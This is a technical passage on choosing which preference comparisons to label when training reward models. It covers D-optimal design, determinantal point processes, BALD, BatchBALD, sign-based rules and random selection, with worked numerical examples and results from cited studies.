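A developer cares more about the reward model's predictions than about the size of an ellipsoid, but a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960 connects the two. A design $\pi$ gives each comparison $z$ a share $\pi(z)$ of the labels. If we ignore the factor $p(1-p)$ for now and define $V=\sum_z\pi(z)\,zz^\top$, the variance of the predicted score difference for a comparison $z$ after $n$ labels is proportional to $z^\top V^{-1}z/n$. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest such variance in the pool. By the theorem, the D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same, and under them the largest value of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ is $d$, the number of dimensions.

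The proof starts with the average of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ over the design's own labels. This is the trace of $V^{-1}V$, which is $d$, so the largest value in the pool is at least $d$. Shifting a small share of the labels from the design as a whole to one comparison $z$ changes $\log\det V$ at the rate $z^\top V^{-1}z-d$. At the D-optimal design no shift can raise the determinant, so no comparison has a value above $d$. Conversely, if no comparison has a value above $d$, no small shift raises the determinant. Because $\log\det V$ is a concave function of the shares, no large shift can raise it either, so the design is D-optimal.

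The same calculation gives the best argument for D-optimal design over random selection. A random sample spreads its labels evenly over the pool, so the average of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ over the pool is also $d$. Under the D-optimal design, no comparison has a variance above that average.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 comparisons have the difference vector $(1,0)$ and one has $(0,1)$. Labelling each comparison once gives a variance of 1/999 for the common kind and 1 for the rare kind. The D-optimal design splits the 1,000 labels equally between the two kinds, so both have a variance of 1/500. This raises the variance of the common kind by about 0.001 and cuts that of the rare kind by a factor of 500. The average variance over the pool is 0.002 under both allocations.

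Maximizing the determinant also scales better with dimension than k-center does. The guaranteed variance is proportional to $d/n$, so it grows linearly with the number of dimensions, whereas the number of labels needed to halve a covering radius grows exponentially. Repeated labels also reduce the variance, which matters when verdicts are noisy. All of this depends on the score being a weighted sum.

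### Diversity and uncertainty in one number

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model predicts an even split and 0.0475 when it gives one answer a 95% chance. The verdict on the lopsided comparison is therefore worth about a fifth as much. The effect of one more label on the determinant shows how this combines with diversity:

$$\det\!\big(M+p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big)=\det M\cdot\big(1+p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z\big)$$

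The gain is the unpredictability of the verdict multiplied by the variance of the predicted score difference, which is large when earlier labels provide little information about that direction.

| Comparison | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Variance of score difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, much studied | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Lopsided, unfamiliar | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 2 | 0.095 |
| Even, unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

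Uncertainty sampling would rank the first and third comparisons equally, since the model predicts 50% for both. D-optimal design ranks the first one last, because there is already plenty of evidence in the existing labels that opinion there is split. If the linear model is right, D-optimal design can separate noise from lack of data without training several heads.

The weighted design requires an estimate of $w$ to compute $p$ for every comparison before choosing which labels to buy. If the current model wrongly gives one answer a 95% chance of being preferred when judges are evenly split, the design undervalues that comparison by a factor of five. Many researchers therefore drop the weight $p(1-p)$ and maximize $\det\sum zz^\top$. This unweighted version measures only diversity and needs no labels, but it favours long difference vectors, which may belong to outliers.

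Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the unweighted and weighted designs in a simulation with five features and known true weights. After 1,000 labels chosen one at a time, the average error in the estimated weights was 3.30 for random selection, 1.84 for the unweighted design and 1.48 for the weighted one. When they chose labels in batches of 100, the errors were 3.32, 2.19 and 1.46. Most of the improvement in this simulation came from diversity, and weighting by how unpredictable the verdicts were added a smaller gain.

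### The same rule in two forms

With fewer labels than dimensions, some direction has no information at all and the determinant is zero for every choice. Bayesian D-optimal design avoids this by starting from a prior belief that each weight is close to zero, with variance $1/\lambda$. The matrix becomes

$$M(S)=\lambda I+\sum_{i\in S}p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top$$

If the remaining uncertainty about $w$ is roughly normal, its entropy is a constant minus half of $\log\det M$. The set that maximizes $\det M$ is therefore expected to leave the least entropy.

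This version leads directly to DPPs. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/\lambda}\;z_i$ for each of $k$ chosen comparisons, so that $M=\lambda(I+Z^\top Z)$. If $ZZ^\top u=su$ for some nonzero $s$, multiplying both sides by $Z^\top$ gives $Z^\top Z(Z^\top u)=s(Z^\top u)$. The matrices $ZZ^\top$ and $Z^\top Z$ therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Adding the identity adds 1 to each eigenvalue, and the zero eigenvalues become ones, which don't affect a product. It follows that

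$$\det(I+Z^\top Z)=\det(I+ZZ^\top)$$

The matrix on the left has one row per embedding dimension and describes uncertainty about the weights. The matrix on the right has one row per chosen comparison and contains their dot products, so its determinant is the one a DPP uses, with $L=I+ZZ^\top$ over the pool. A Bayesian D-optimal batch is the most probable set of size $k$ under that DPP. Each comparison's score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\lVert z\rVert$, and the similarity between two comparisons is the cosine of the angle between their difference vectors.

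Adding the identity weakens the repulsion. For $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $\lambda=1$ and weights of 1, the determinants become 3.36 for $ab$, 4 for $ac$ and 3.64 for $bc$. The order is unchanged, but a DPP would now return the three pairs 31%, 36% and 33% of the time. A large $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random, because no label adds much information to a strong prior.

The two methods still differ in how they treat the order of the answers. Swapping the answers turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged, so D-optimal design treats both orders as the same question. The distance-based similarity in the robot experiments treats $z$ and $-z$ as very different, so a batch chosen with it could contain the same question twice, with the answers swapped.

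### Choosing greedily

Finding the set with the largest determinant is computationally hard, so most methods build the batch one comparison at a time. At each step they add the comparison with the largest $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$ and update $M$. The formula for $M$ doesn't contain the judges' verdicts, so a developer can choose a whole batch before sending any of it to them.

The update also removes most of the value of near-copies. Suppose a comparison has $p=0.5$ and a variance of 8, so its product is 2. Adding it to the batch lowers the variance to $8/(1+2)$, or about 2.7, so an exact copy would have a product of about 0.67.

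Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. In the example with $\lambda=1$, all three items tie at the first step. If the algorithm starts with $b$, it then adds $c$ and ends with a determinant of 3.64, whereas $a$ and $c$ would have given 4. Its gain in log determinant is 93% of the maximum.

A general theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain in the log-determinant. It applies because labels have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a comparison to a set never raises the log-determinant by more than adding it to a subset of that set. Let $G$ be the gain from the best $k$ comparisons. Adding all of them to the current set would bring its gain to at least $G$, so at least one of them closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. The greedy pick closes at least as much. After $k$ picks, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^kG$,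 which is less than $G/e$.

Because the guarantee applies to the logarithm of the determinant, it allows large losses in the determinant. If the best batch would multiply the determinant by a million, the greedy batch is guaranteed to multiply it by only about 6,200. The guarantee is much weaker for a DPP without the added identity, because adding an item can shrink the volume. The greedy determinant can then fall short of the best one by a factor that grows faster than exponentially in $k$. Bıyık and colleagues developed an algorithm that limits this factor to $e^k$, but they used the greedy algorithm in their main experiments because it is much faster.

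### What the theorems cover

Several groups have proved guarantees for optimal design on preference data. Their results differ mainly in how they handle $p(1-p)$.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use the unweighted version. They extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to questions in which a judge ranks several answers, so each question contributes many difference vectors. For a fixed number of answers, they prove that the squared error on the worst question shrinks in proportion to $d^2/n$, up to logarithmic factors. They also give an example in which uniform sampling can't match this rate because a single question carries all the information about one feature.

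Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also use the unweighted version and choose all the comparisons before seeing any verdict. They measure how much true score a developer loses by trusting the learned reward model to pick the best answer, on the prompt where that loss is greatest. They show that the loss is at most a multiple of $d/\sqrt n$, again up to logarithms. They also prove that no other way of choosing comparisons can do much better in the worst case, since for every method the loss is at least a smaller multiple of $d/\sqrt n$ on some pool and reward.

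Both papers assume that the embeddings and the weight vector have length at most 1. Two answers' scores then differ by at most 2, so no answer can win more than 88% of the time. This keeps $p(1-p)$ between 0.105 and 0.25, so leaving it out does little harm. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit with two answers per question. The assumption rules out the lopsided comparisons for which the weighted design would differ most from the unweighted one.

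The second guarantee is limited in practice. The constant in Scheid and colleagues' upper bound is about 18,000 times the one in their lower bound, and both results require at least $d^2$ labels, which is more than 9 million for an embedding of 3,072 numbers. Their method is nearly the best possible on the hardest pool, but random selection may do just as well on an ordinary one.

Liu and colleagues keep the factor $p(1-p)$ and re-estimate it as labels arrive. They prove that the distribution of the estimated weights approaches the one the ideal weighted design would give as the number of labels grows. Their method also chooses who judges each comparison. It gives annotator $j$ a reliability $\beta$, so that answer 1 wins with probability $\sigma(\beta\,w\cdot z)$ and a verdict adds $\beta^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the information matrix.

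A less reliable annotator can be more informative. If the true scores differ by 2, an annotator with $\beta=1$ picks the better answer 88% of the time and contributes a factor of 0.105. One with $\beta=2$ picks it 98% of the time and contributes only 0.071. The more reliable annotator's verdict is almost certain in advance, while the other's occasional mistakes help show how large the gap is. This result depends on the annotators' errors following the formula exactly.

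*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies an agent that learns to act while it asks for preferences. The agent collects a batch of possible comparisons, uses greedy unweighted D-optimal design to choose which to submit, and re-estimates the reward before starting the next batch. It stops submitting once the determinant reaches the value it would have if every comparison in the batch were labelled once. The bound on the agent's total loss has the same form as the bound for a simpler algorithm that submits every comparison. The theorem therefore shows that selection does little harm, but evidence that it saves labels has to come from experiments.

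In their test, a simulated cart had to balance a pole, with preferences generated from the true reward. The version with optimal design performed best and used significantly fewer questions. Mukherjee and colleagues tested their design on 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's preference data, reducing each prompt and answer to a few numbers, for 36 features in all. Their design needed 300 labels to match what the closest alternatives, including uniform sampling, achieved with 1,000. But they generated the labels from the same linear model that the design assumes, so they didn't test how well the design works when that model is wrong.

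The results on real preferences are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 labels from a public dataset that records who rated each answer, with 3,072-dimensional embeddings from a frozen language model. They had each reward model pick the best of two to four answers to a prompt and averaged the human ratings of its picks.

| Method | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons and annotators | 68.7 | 69.3 |
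| Unweighted design, random annotators | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Weighted design, random annotators | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Weighted design for comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Choosing comparisons and annotators together worked best, but choosing only the comparisons did no better than random selection and usually did worse. With batches of 100, the weighted choice of comparisons also scored below random selection on all nine reported RewardBench tests.

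One possible cause is that their batch version takes the comparisons with the highest products without updating $M$ within the batch, so it can fill a batch with near-copies. Another is that the experiment had fewer than two labels per dimension, while the theory describes what happens with many. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, the largest variance under any design without a prior is at least $4d/n$. With 3,072 dimensions and 5,000 labels, that bound is about 2.5, which is a standard deviation of 1.6 in the score difference. This is nearly as large as the score difference of 1.7 that corresponds to an 85–15 split of opinion.

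### When the model is wrong

The main objection to D-optimal design is that it depends too heavily on the model being correct. Suppose a researcher wants to fit a straight line to measurements on the interval from −1 to 1. Each measurement at $x$ has the vector $(1,x)$, and the determinant of $V$ is the variance of the chosen $x$ values. The variance is largest with half the measurements at −1 and half at 1, so the D-optimal design takes none in between. This is the right choice if the true relationship is a straight line, because measurements at the ends give the most precise estimate of its slope.

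Now suppose the true function is $y=x^2$. The measurements at both ends equal 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1, while the true value in the middle is 0. More labels at the ends make the researcher more confident in the wrong line, and nothing in the data reveals the error. With measurements spread evenly over the interval, a straight line would still be wrong, but its average squared error would be 0.09 instead of 0.53, and the curve would be visible in the data.

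The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose judges like longer answers up to about 300 words and dislike them beyond that, but the reward model's score is linear in length. Under this model, the most informative comparisons pair the shortest answers with the longest. Labels on these pairs show which extreme judges prefer, but not that they prefer medium-length answers to both. Unlike D-optimal design, k-center and a DPP with a distance-based similarity would label some medium-length answers.

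Defenders of D-optimal design reply that the score has to be linear only in the embedding, and a language model's embedding is a complicated function of the text. A score that curves with length can still be linear in the right features. If the vector in the example is $(1,x,x^2)$, the D-optimal design puts a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1, and the fit is correct. The extra dimension raises the guaranteed variance from $2/n$ to $3/n$. This reply is strong for a rich embedding but weak for one cut down to a few dozen numbers to make the design practical. For the 36 features in the test on Anthropic's data, the theorem implies that some optimal design uses at most 666 of the 2,000 prompts.

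A second reply is to let the features change by retraining the network after each batch and computing the next design from its new last layer, as Shen and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing $z$ with the gradient of the score difference with respect to all the trainable parameters. Any smooth model is approximately linear in its parameters near the current estimate, so the same formula applies. They have no theorem for this case, and for a large network they would have to approximate the information matrix. In a simulation with a mildly nonlinear reward, their weighted choice of comparisons had an error of 0.66, against 1.57 for random selection, but the model had only five parameters.

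Retraining helps only if the labels contain evidence of the missing feature. A network trained only on labels from the two ends of the interval has no evidence of a bend between them, and its next design may return to the ends. The first batch therefore has to be chosen another way, and Liu and colleagues suggest drawing it from varied clusters of prompts. A developer can also reserve part of every later batch for random comparisons, where a bend would cause prediction errors that would not appear on the comparisons the design selects.

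## The case for asking where the reward model is unsure

Uncertainty rules choose comparisons whose verdicts the reward model can't predict, wherever they lie in the pool. Suppose a prompt asks about inheritance law in medieval Iceland, and one answer is clear and relevant while the other repeats a single word two hundred times. If no labelled prompt resembles this one, k-center selection will probably choose it, and unweighted D-optimal design may too. But any reward model that has learned to penalize gibberish already predicts the verdict, so there is little point in paying a judge to confirm it.

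### The most a verdict can teach

If a reward model gives answer 1 a probability $p$ of winning, the entropy of the verdict in bits is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a verdict is 1 bit when the reward model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.47 bits when it gives one response a 90% chance, and 0.08 bits at 99%. On average, a verdict can't provide more information about the reward model's weights than its own entropy. A developer would therefore need at least 13 comparisons at 99% to learn as much as one at 50% could provide. This is the best argument for uncertainty sampling, because the limit holds for any model and any prompt.

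The limit applies to a prediction averaged over all the weights that fit the labels so far, which can differ a lot from the prediction of the single best estimate. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) uses a standard approximation for the linear model. If the estimated score difference is $m$ and its variance is $s^2$, the averaged prediction is about $\sigma\big(m/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}\big)$. A score difference of 2.94 gives a prediction of 95% when there is no doubt about the weights, 90% when the variance is 2, and 73% when it is 20. An unfamiliar comparison therefore scores highly when the model can't predict it, while the prediction for the Icelandic one stays near 100% because all the plausible weights give the same answer.

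Entropy sampling picks the comparisons with the highest entropy $h(p)$, which for two possible verdicts are those where $p$ is closest to 50%. Its weakness is that entropy also includes the noise in the labels.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced, subtracts the noise. For an ensemble of $K$ reward models that give answer 1 probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$,

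$$\text{BALD}=h\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k h(p_k)$$

This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions.

| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 0.5, half 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
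| All 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Entropy sampling gives the top two rows the same score. BALD gives zero to the comparison where every ensemble member assigns each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and about half a bit to the one where the members disagree.

The formula equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights, because learning the verdict reduces uncertainty about the weights by as much, on average, as learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the verdict. Computing the drop directly would require updating the model for both possible verdicts on every candidate, or 40,000 updates for a pool of 20,000. Houlsby and colleagues' version requires only the current ensemble's predictions.

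BALD also ranks comparisons in nearly the same order as weighted D-optimal design when the members' score differences have a small variance $s^2$. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, so the members' probabilities have a variance of about $p^2(1-p)^2s^2$. The entropy curve, in natural logarithms, has a second derivative of $-1/(p(1-p))$, so BALD is about half the variance of the probabilities divided by $p(1-p)$, which is $\tfrac12p(1-p)s^2$. Weighted D-optimal design ranks comparisons by $p(1-p)s^2$. When $s^2$ is large, the two rules can differ because the gain in log determinant can grow without limit, whereas BALD never exceeds one bit.

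Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods on small data sets, including three preference tasks. It was the best or among the best on all of them. Entropy sampling matched BALD when there was no noise, but it did badly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes, and human preferences are noisy enough for this difference to matter.

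### A wide interval that excludes zero

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that predicting which answer wins requires only the sign of the score difference. Once a confidence interval for that difference excludes zero, the sign is settled, and using more labels to narrow the interval is wasteful. They conclude that D-optimal and G-optimal designs, which are meant to make the estimated scores precise, have the wrong aim for preferences.

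Their rule scores each comparison by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the absolute value of its estimated score difference. This is how much the half-width would have to shrink for the interval to exclude zero.

| Estimated score difference | Half-width | Interval | Half-width minus absolute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 |
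| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on width picks the top row, where the winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling with a single model picks the bottom row because its estimate, 0.1, is closest to zero, even though earlier labels have shown that the answers are almost tied. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the middle row.

An example in the paper shows how much this can matter. It uses a pool of $d$ comparisons, each of which depends on its own weight, so labeling one reveals nothing about the others. The true score difference is 1 for all but one of them and a small number $\varepsilon$ for the last. The half-width of an interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ labels, so the number of labels needed to determine the sign of a score difference is proportional to one over that difference squared. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 1 label for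 each easy comparison and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the hard one.

A rule in the style of G-optimal design always labels the comparison with the widest interval, so it labels every comparison about equally often. By the time the hard comparison has the $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels it needs, every other comparison has about as many, for a total of about $d/\varepsilon^2$. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling each easy comparison once its sign is settled, which reduces the total to about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first rule uses about 10,000 labels and the second about 200.

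The theorem covers only the G-optimal rule, but greedy weighted D-optimal design does no better on this pool. After a comparison has been labeled $t$ times, its variance is $1/(p(1-p)t)$. The D-optimal rule multiplies this variance by $p(1-p)$, which leaves $1/t$, so it also labels the comparisons in turn.

### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The linear model is correct, so a narrow interval really does contain the true score difference.
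- The goal is to get every sign in the pool right, including the sign of the closest comparison.
- No comparison is an exact tie.
- Judges can label the same comparison as often as needed, with independent errors.

The pool is also unusually favourable to the rule. In a real embedding, comparisons share weights, so labels on easy comparisons help settle hard ones and the width-only rule wastes fewer labels. The proof's constants are so large that each easy comparison needs nearly 1,000 labels at a 5% chance of error. The ratio between the two totals is therefore more informative than either total.

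Zhao and Jun also prove a more general theorem about a different algorithm, which works in rounds and removes comparisons as their signs become clear. If the true score differences are bounded, the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. But the algorithm begins with a warm-up whose length grows with $d^2$. By their formula, the warm-up would need more than a billion labels for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. The simple rule is more practical and did better than random selection in their tests on Anthropic's data, but its theoretical guarantee covers only the constructed pool.

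### Is a near-tie worth settling?

A score difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of judges prefer one answer and 47.5% the other. Estimating that split to within 2.5 points would take about 1,500 verdicts. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, its accuracy on that comparison falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. A developer who uses the model to choose between the two answers then gets one that is worse by only 0.1. In the example above, half of the 200 labels go to this one comparison.

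Zhao and Jun defend their goal by pointing out that a reward model should rank all the answers to a prompt, not just find the best one. This is a good reason to care about second and third place, but it doesn't make the order of two nearly equal answers important. A better defence is that a developer can stop the rule early by setting a tolerance, such as 0.1, and dropping any comparison whose interval lies entirely within that distance of zero. Without a tolerance, an exact tie would eventually use up the whole remaining budget, since its interval would never exclude zero.

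In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) instead looked for pairs of answers with large predicted gaps in score. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implied score depends on how much more likely training has made that answer. In their experiment on Reddit summaries, they drew 8,192 prompts and kept the 2,048 for which the model's answers had the highest entropy. They generated two answers to each and sent the 128 pairs with the largest gaps in implied score to GPT-4 for labeling. A simpler version skipped the entropy step.

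Their argument rests on the large correction that follows a confident mistake, but the average correction also depends on how often such mistakes occur. Suppose the model gives answer 1 a probability $p$ of winning and the true probability is $q$. The size of the correction is $1-p$ if answer 1 wins and $p$ if it loses, so the average is $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$. For a near-tie with $p=0.5$, the average is 0.5. For $p=0.95$, it exceeds 0.5 only if $q$ is below 0.5, that is, if the model's confident prediction is wrong more often than right.

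The simpler version still beat random selection. With 512 labels, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 56% under random selection. On film reviews with 256 labels, the model beat its untrained version 82% of the time, compared with 76%. Choosing prompts by entropy alone brought no consistent gain. The simpler version may have helped because answers with very different scores also tend to differ in more ways, so each verdict gives information about more of the model's weights. In that case, part of the benefit would come from the length of the difference vector, which D-optimal design also rewards.

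### When the uncertainty estimate is poor

All of these rules rely on uncertainty estimates from a model that has seen few labels. Muldrew and colleagues found no difference between their methods after the first 128 labels, which they had chosen with a model not yet trained on any of the judge's preferences. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD did poorly on the first few labels in some tasks, and Zhao and Jun found the same with plain uncertainty sampling. The usual remedy is to choose the first batch at random, but that helps only if the estimates soon become reliable.

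In an early test on language models, they did not. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on the Reddit summaries, mainly with a language model of 417 million parameters. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and labelled the one that a rule ranked highest, until they had 4,096. They tried three rules:

- Uncertainty sampling took the comparison closest to 50%.
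- A variance rule took the one on which an ensemble's predictions varied most.
- Thompson sampling picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

None of the three was significantly better than random selection, on Reddit posts or on news articles.

To find out why, they trained a model on the full data set, treated its predictions as the truth, and compared an ensemble's disagreement on each comparison with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar, since all of them started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in a randomly initialized last layer and in the labels each one saw. Fine-tuning from a shared model reduces the number of labels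 needed because the members stay close to it, but this also makes them wrong on the same comparisons. For uncertainty sampling, they blamed label noise, which varied widely between comparisons and could hide the uncertainty that more data would remove.

The experiment was a weak test of what selection can achieve. Even with the full training set, the main model reached only 62% accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons, which left little room for one rule to beat another. Choosing from 16 candidates at a time also limited how selective a rule could be. But the low correlations are direct evidence that ensemble disagreement can predict error poorly, and the problem the researchers identified applies to any ensemble whose members share one pretrained model.

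### Near-copies in a batch

BALD scores comparisons one at a time, so it can fill a batch with near-copies. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, fix this by scoring the batch as a whole:

$$\text{BatchBALD}=H(y_1,\dots,y_b)-\frac1K\sum_k\sum_{i=1}^{b}h(p_{k,i})$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of all $b$ verdicts taken together, averaged over the ensemble, and $p_{k,i}$ is member $k$'s prediction for comparison $i$.

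BALD gives the comparison on which half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9 a score of 0.53 bits, and it gives an exact copy the same score, for a total of 1.06. But the two verdicts will probably match. The ensemble gives a 41% chance that answer 1 wins both times, a 41% chance that it loses both times, and a 9% chance of each mixed result. The joint entropy is 1.68 bits, and subtracting the 0.94 bits of entropy in each member's own predictions leaves 0.74, so the copy adds only 0.21 bits. A different comparison, on which the members split between 0.2 and 0.8 in a way unrelated to the first split, would add 0.28. BatchBALD would therefore choose the new comparison, whereas BALD would choose the copy because it still counts the full 0.53 bits.

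Kirsch and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. When they included three slightly altered copies of every image and labelled ten at a time, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still did well. Without the copies, BatchBALD typically needed 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and BALD needed 120.

The method is harder to use for large batches. A batch of $b$ comparisons has $2^b$ possible sets of verdicts, so beyond a few comparisons the joint entropy has to be estimated from random samples. The size of the ensemble also limits the method, because verdicts can at most identify which member is right. For ten members, that is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, of information, so after a handful of comparisons the ensemble is little help in choosing the rest of a batch of 320.

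Bayesian D-optimal design avoids that limit by replacing the ensemble with a continuous range of weights, and its log determinant approximates the same joint information. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a whole language model. It represents each comparison by the difference between the gradients of its two answers' scores, compressed to a few thousand numbers. It scales every gradient to the same length, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short texts. As in greedy D-optimal design, it updates the information matrix after each pick. Melo and colleagues instead add a term to the uncertainty score that favours prompts unlike those already chosen.

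A solution that takes less computation is to choose prompts at random, with better odds for higher scores. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) tested this in *SPROUT* while tuning an image generator on eight prompts in each of 100 rounds. They scored prompts by predicted effect on training rather than by uncertainty about a label, but the batching problem is the same. When they took the eight highest-scoring prompts each round, they used only 279 to 461 distinct prompts per run, and one prompt came up 78 times. When they instead went through the pool in random order and accepted each prompt with a probability between 10% and 100%, depending on its score, they used about 790. The average gain over uniform sampling was also larger, at 0.014 against 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, although with three runs per method the difference could be chance.

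Hu and colleagues scored each prompt by the variance of its rewards. One run that selected the top eight prompts collapsed completely, while no run with random acceptance did. In another version, 87% of the top-scoring prompts gave more varied rewards than a typical uniformly chosen prompt, but training went no better than with uniform sampling. The chosen prompts were also more similar to each other than prompts in a uniform sample.

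Random acceptance doesn't measure similarity, so a large cluster of high-scoring near-copies will still take up much of a batch. But it does limit the harm from bad scores. For prompts new to training, the rank correlation between Hu and colleagues' predictions and the measured effects was only 0.03 in the early rounds and 0.17 in the last twenty. With scores that weak, prompts reach the top of the ranking mostly through error, whereas a batch chosen by random acceptance stays close to a random sample.

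## The case for choosing at random

Random selection needs no embeddings and no interim reward model, and a developer can draw the whole sample before collecting any labels. It also has statistical advantages. Researchers usually treat it as a baseline, and cleverer rules have often failed to beat it.

### An unbiased sample of the pool

If a developer draws comparisons uniformly from the pool, a fixed reward model's average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its average loss on the whole pool. This isn't true of other rules. Suppose half the pool is easy comparisons, on which the model's average loss is 0.2, and half is hard ones, on which it is 0.69. The average for the pool is 0.445, but if an uncertainty rule picks nine hard comparisons for every easy one, the average for the labelled set is 0.64. According to *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), almost all research on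 active learning (letting a rule choose what to label) trains on an average distorted in this way.

Weighting the comparisons can remove the bias. Here each easy comparison would count 5 times and each hard one 0.56 times, which brings the average back to 0.445. But a tenth of the labels then carry half the weight, so the estimate becomes noisier. Weighting also works only if every item had some chance of being selected. Greedy k-center gives most of the pool no chance, so weighting cannot correct its bias.

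The bias does less harm to training than this suggests. If the reward model has the right form, choosing comparisons by their text doesn't bias its weights, because the judges would give the same verdicts however the comparisons were chosen. If the form is wrong, the model fits best where the labels are, as with the straight line fitted to a curve. Even then, correcting the bias can make the model worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that overfitting leads flexible models to underestimate their loss, while choosing difficult items leads to an overestimate. The two errors partly cancel, so removing only one may not improve the model.

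The case for random selection is stronger for evaluating a reward model than for training it. With 1,000 random held-out comparisons, a developer can estimate an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. A developer who trains on selected comparisons still needs a random sample like this to measure the model's accuracy on the pool.

### What a random sample misses

If coding questions make up 10% of the pool, 1,000 random labels will include about 100 of them, give or take 10, but a rarer kind may not appear at all. The chance that $n$ labels miss a kind that makes up a share $q$ of a large pool is

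$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}$$

| Share of the pool | Chance of no label after 1,000 | Chance of no label after 5,000 | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.7% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 61% | about 30,000 |

Leaving one rare kind of prompt unlabeled hardly affects average accuracy. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the pool, the reward model might guess and be right 50% of the time, when a label would have raised that to 70%. Accuracy over the whole pool would then be 0.02 percentage points lower, which is too small a difference for an ordinary test to detect.

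Random sampling loses more when there are many rare kinds of prompt. Suppose half the pool consists of 500 kinds with a share of 0.1% each. A random sample of 1,000 misses about 184 of them, which together make up 18% of the pool, and uses about as many labels on repeats of other rare kinds. A perfect diversity rule would move those labels to the missed kinds. If one label raised accuracy on a kind from 50% to 70%, overall accuracy would rise by 3.7 points. With 5,000 labels, the random sample misses only about three kinds, and the possible gain falls below 0.1 points.

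Diversity rules therefore help most when rare kinds of prompt together make up a large share of the test, the budget is below about $3/q$, and the reward model can't predict the verdicts on rare kinds from more common prompts. The last condition is the hardest to check. For example, a model that has learned to score accurate answers about cooking higher may need no labels to do the same for beekeeping. Rare kinds also matter more if the prompts seen in use differ from those in the pool.

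Moser and colleagues estimate that random selection tends to fall behind once about 90% of the data is discarded. Developers who pay people to label data often leave more than that unlabelled.

### What selection costs

A selection rule that uses embeddings has to run a language model over the whole pool, including the examples it rejects. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, estimate that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads and six for each token it trains on. If a developer selects 1% of the pool and trains on it twice, reading the pool takes about 17 times as much computation as the training. The ratio falls as the selected share grows. In their experiments on a pool of 5.8 million examples, the gains from the best selection method justified its extra computation only when it selected roughly 326,000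 examples or more.

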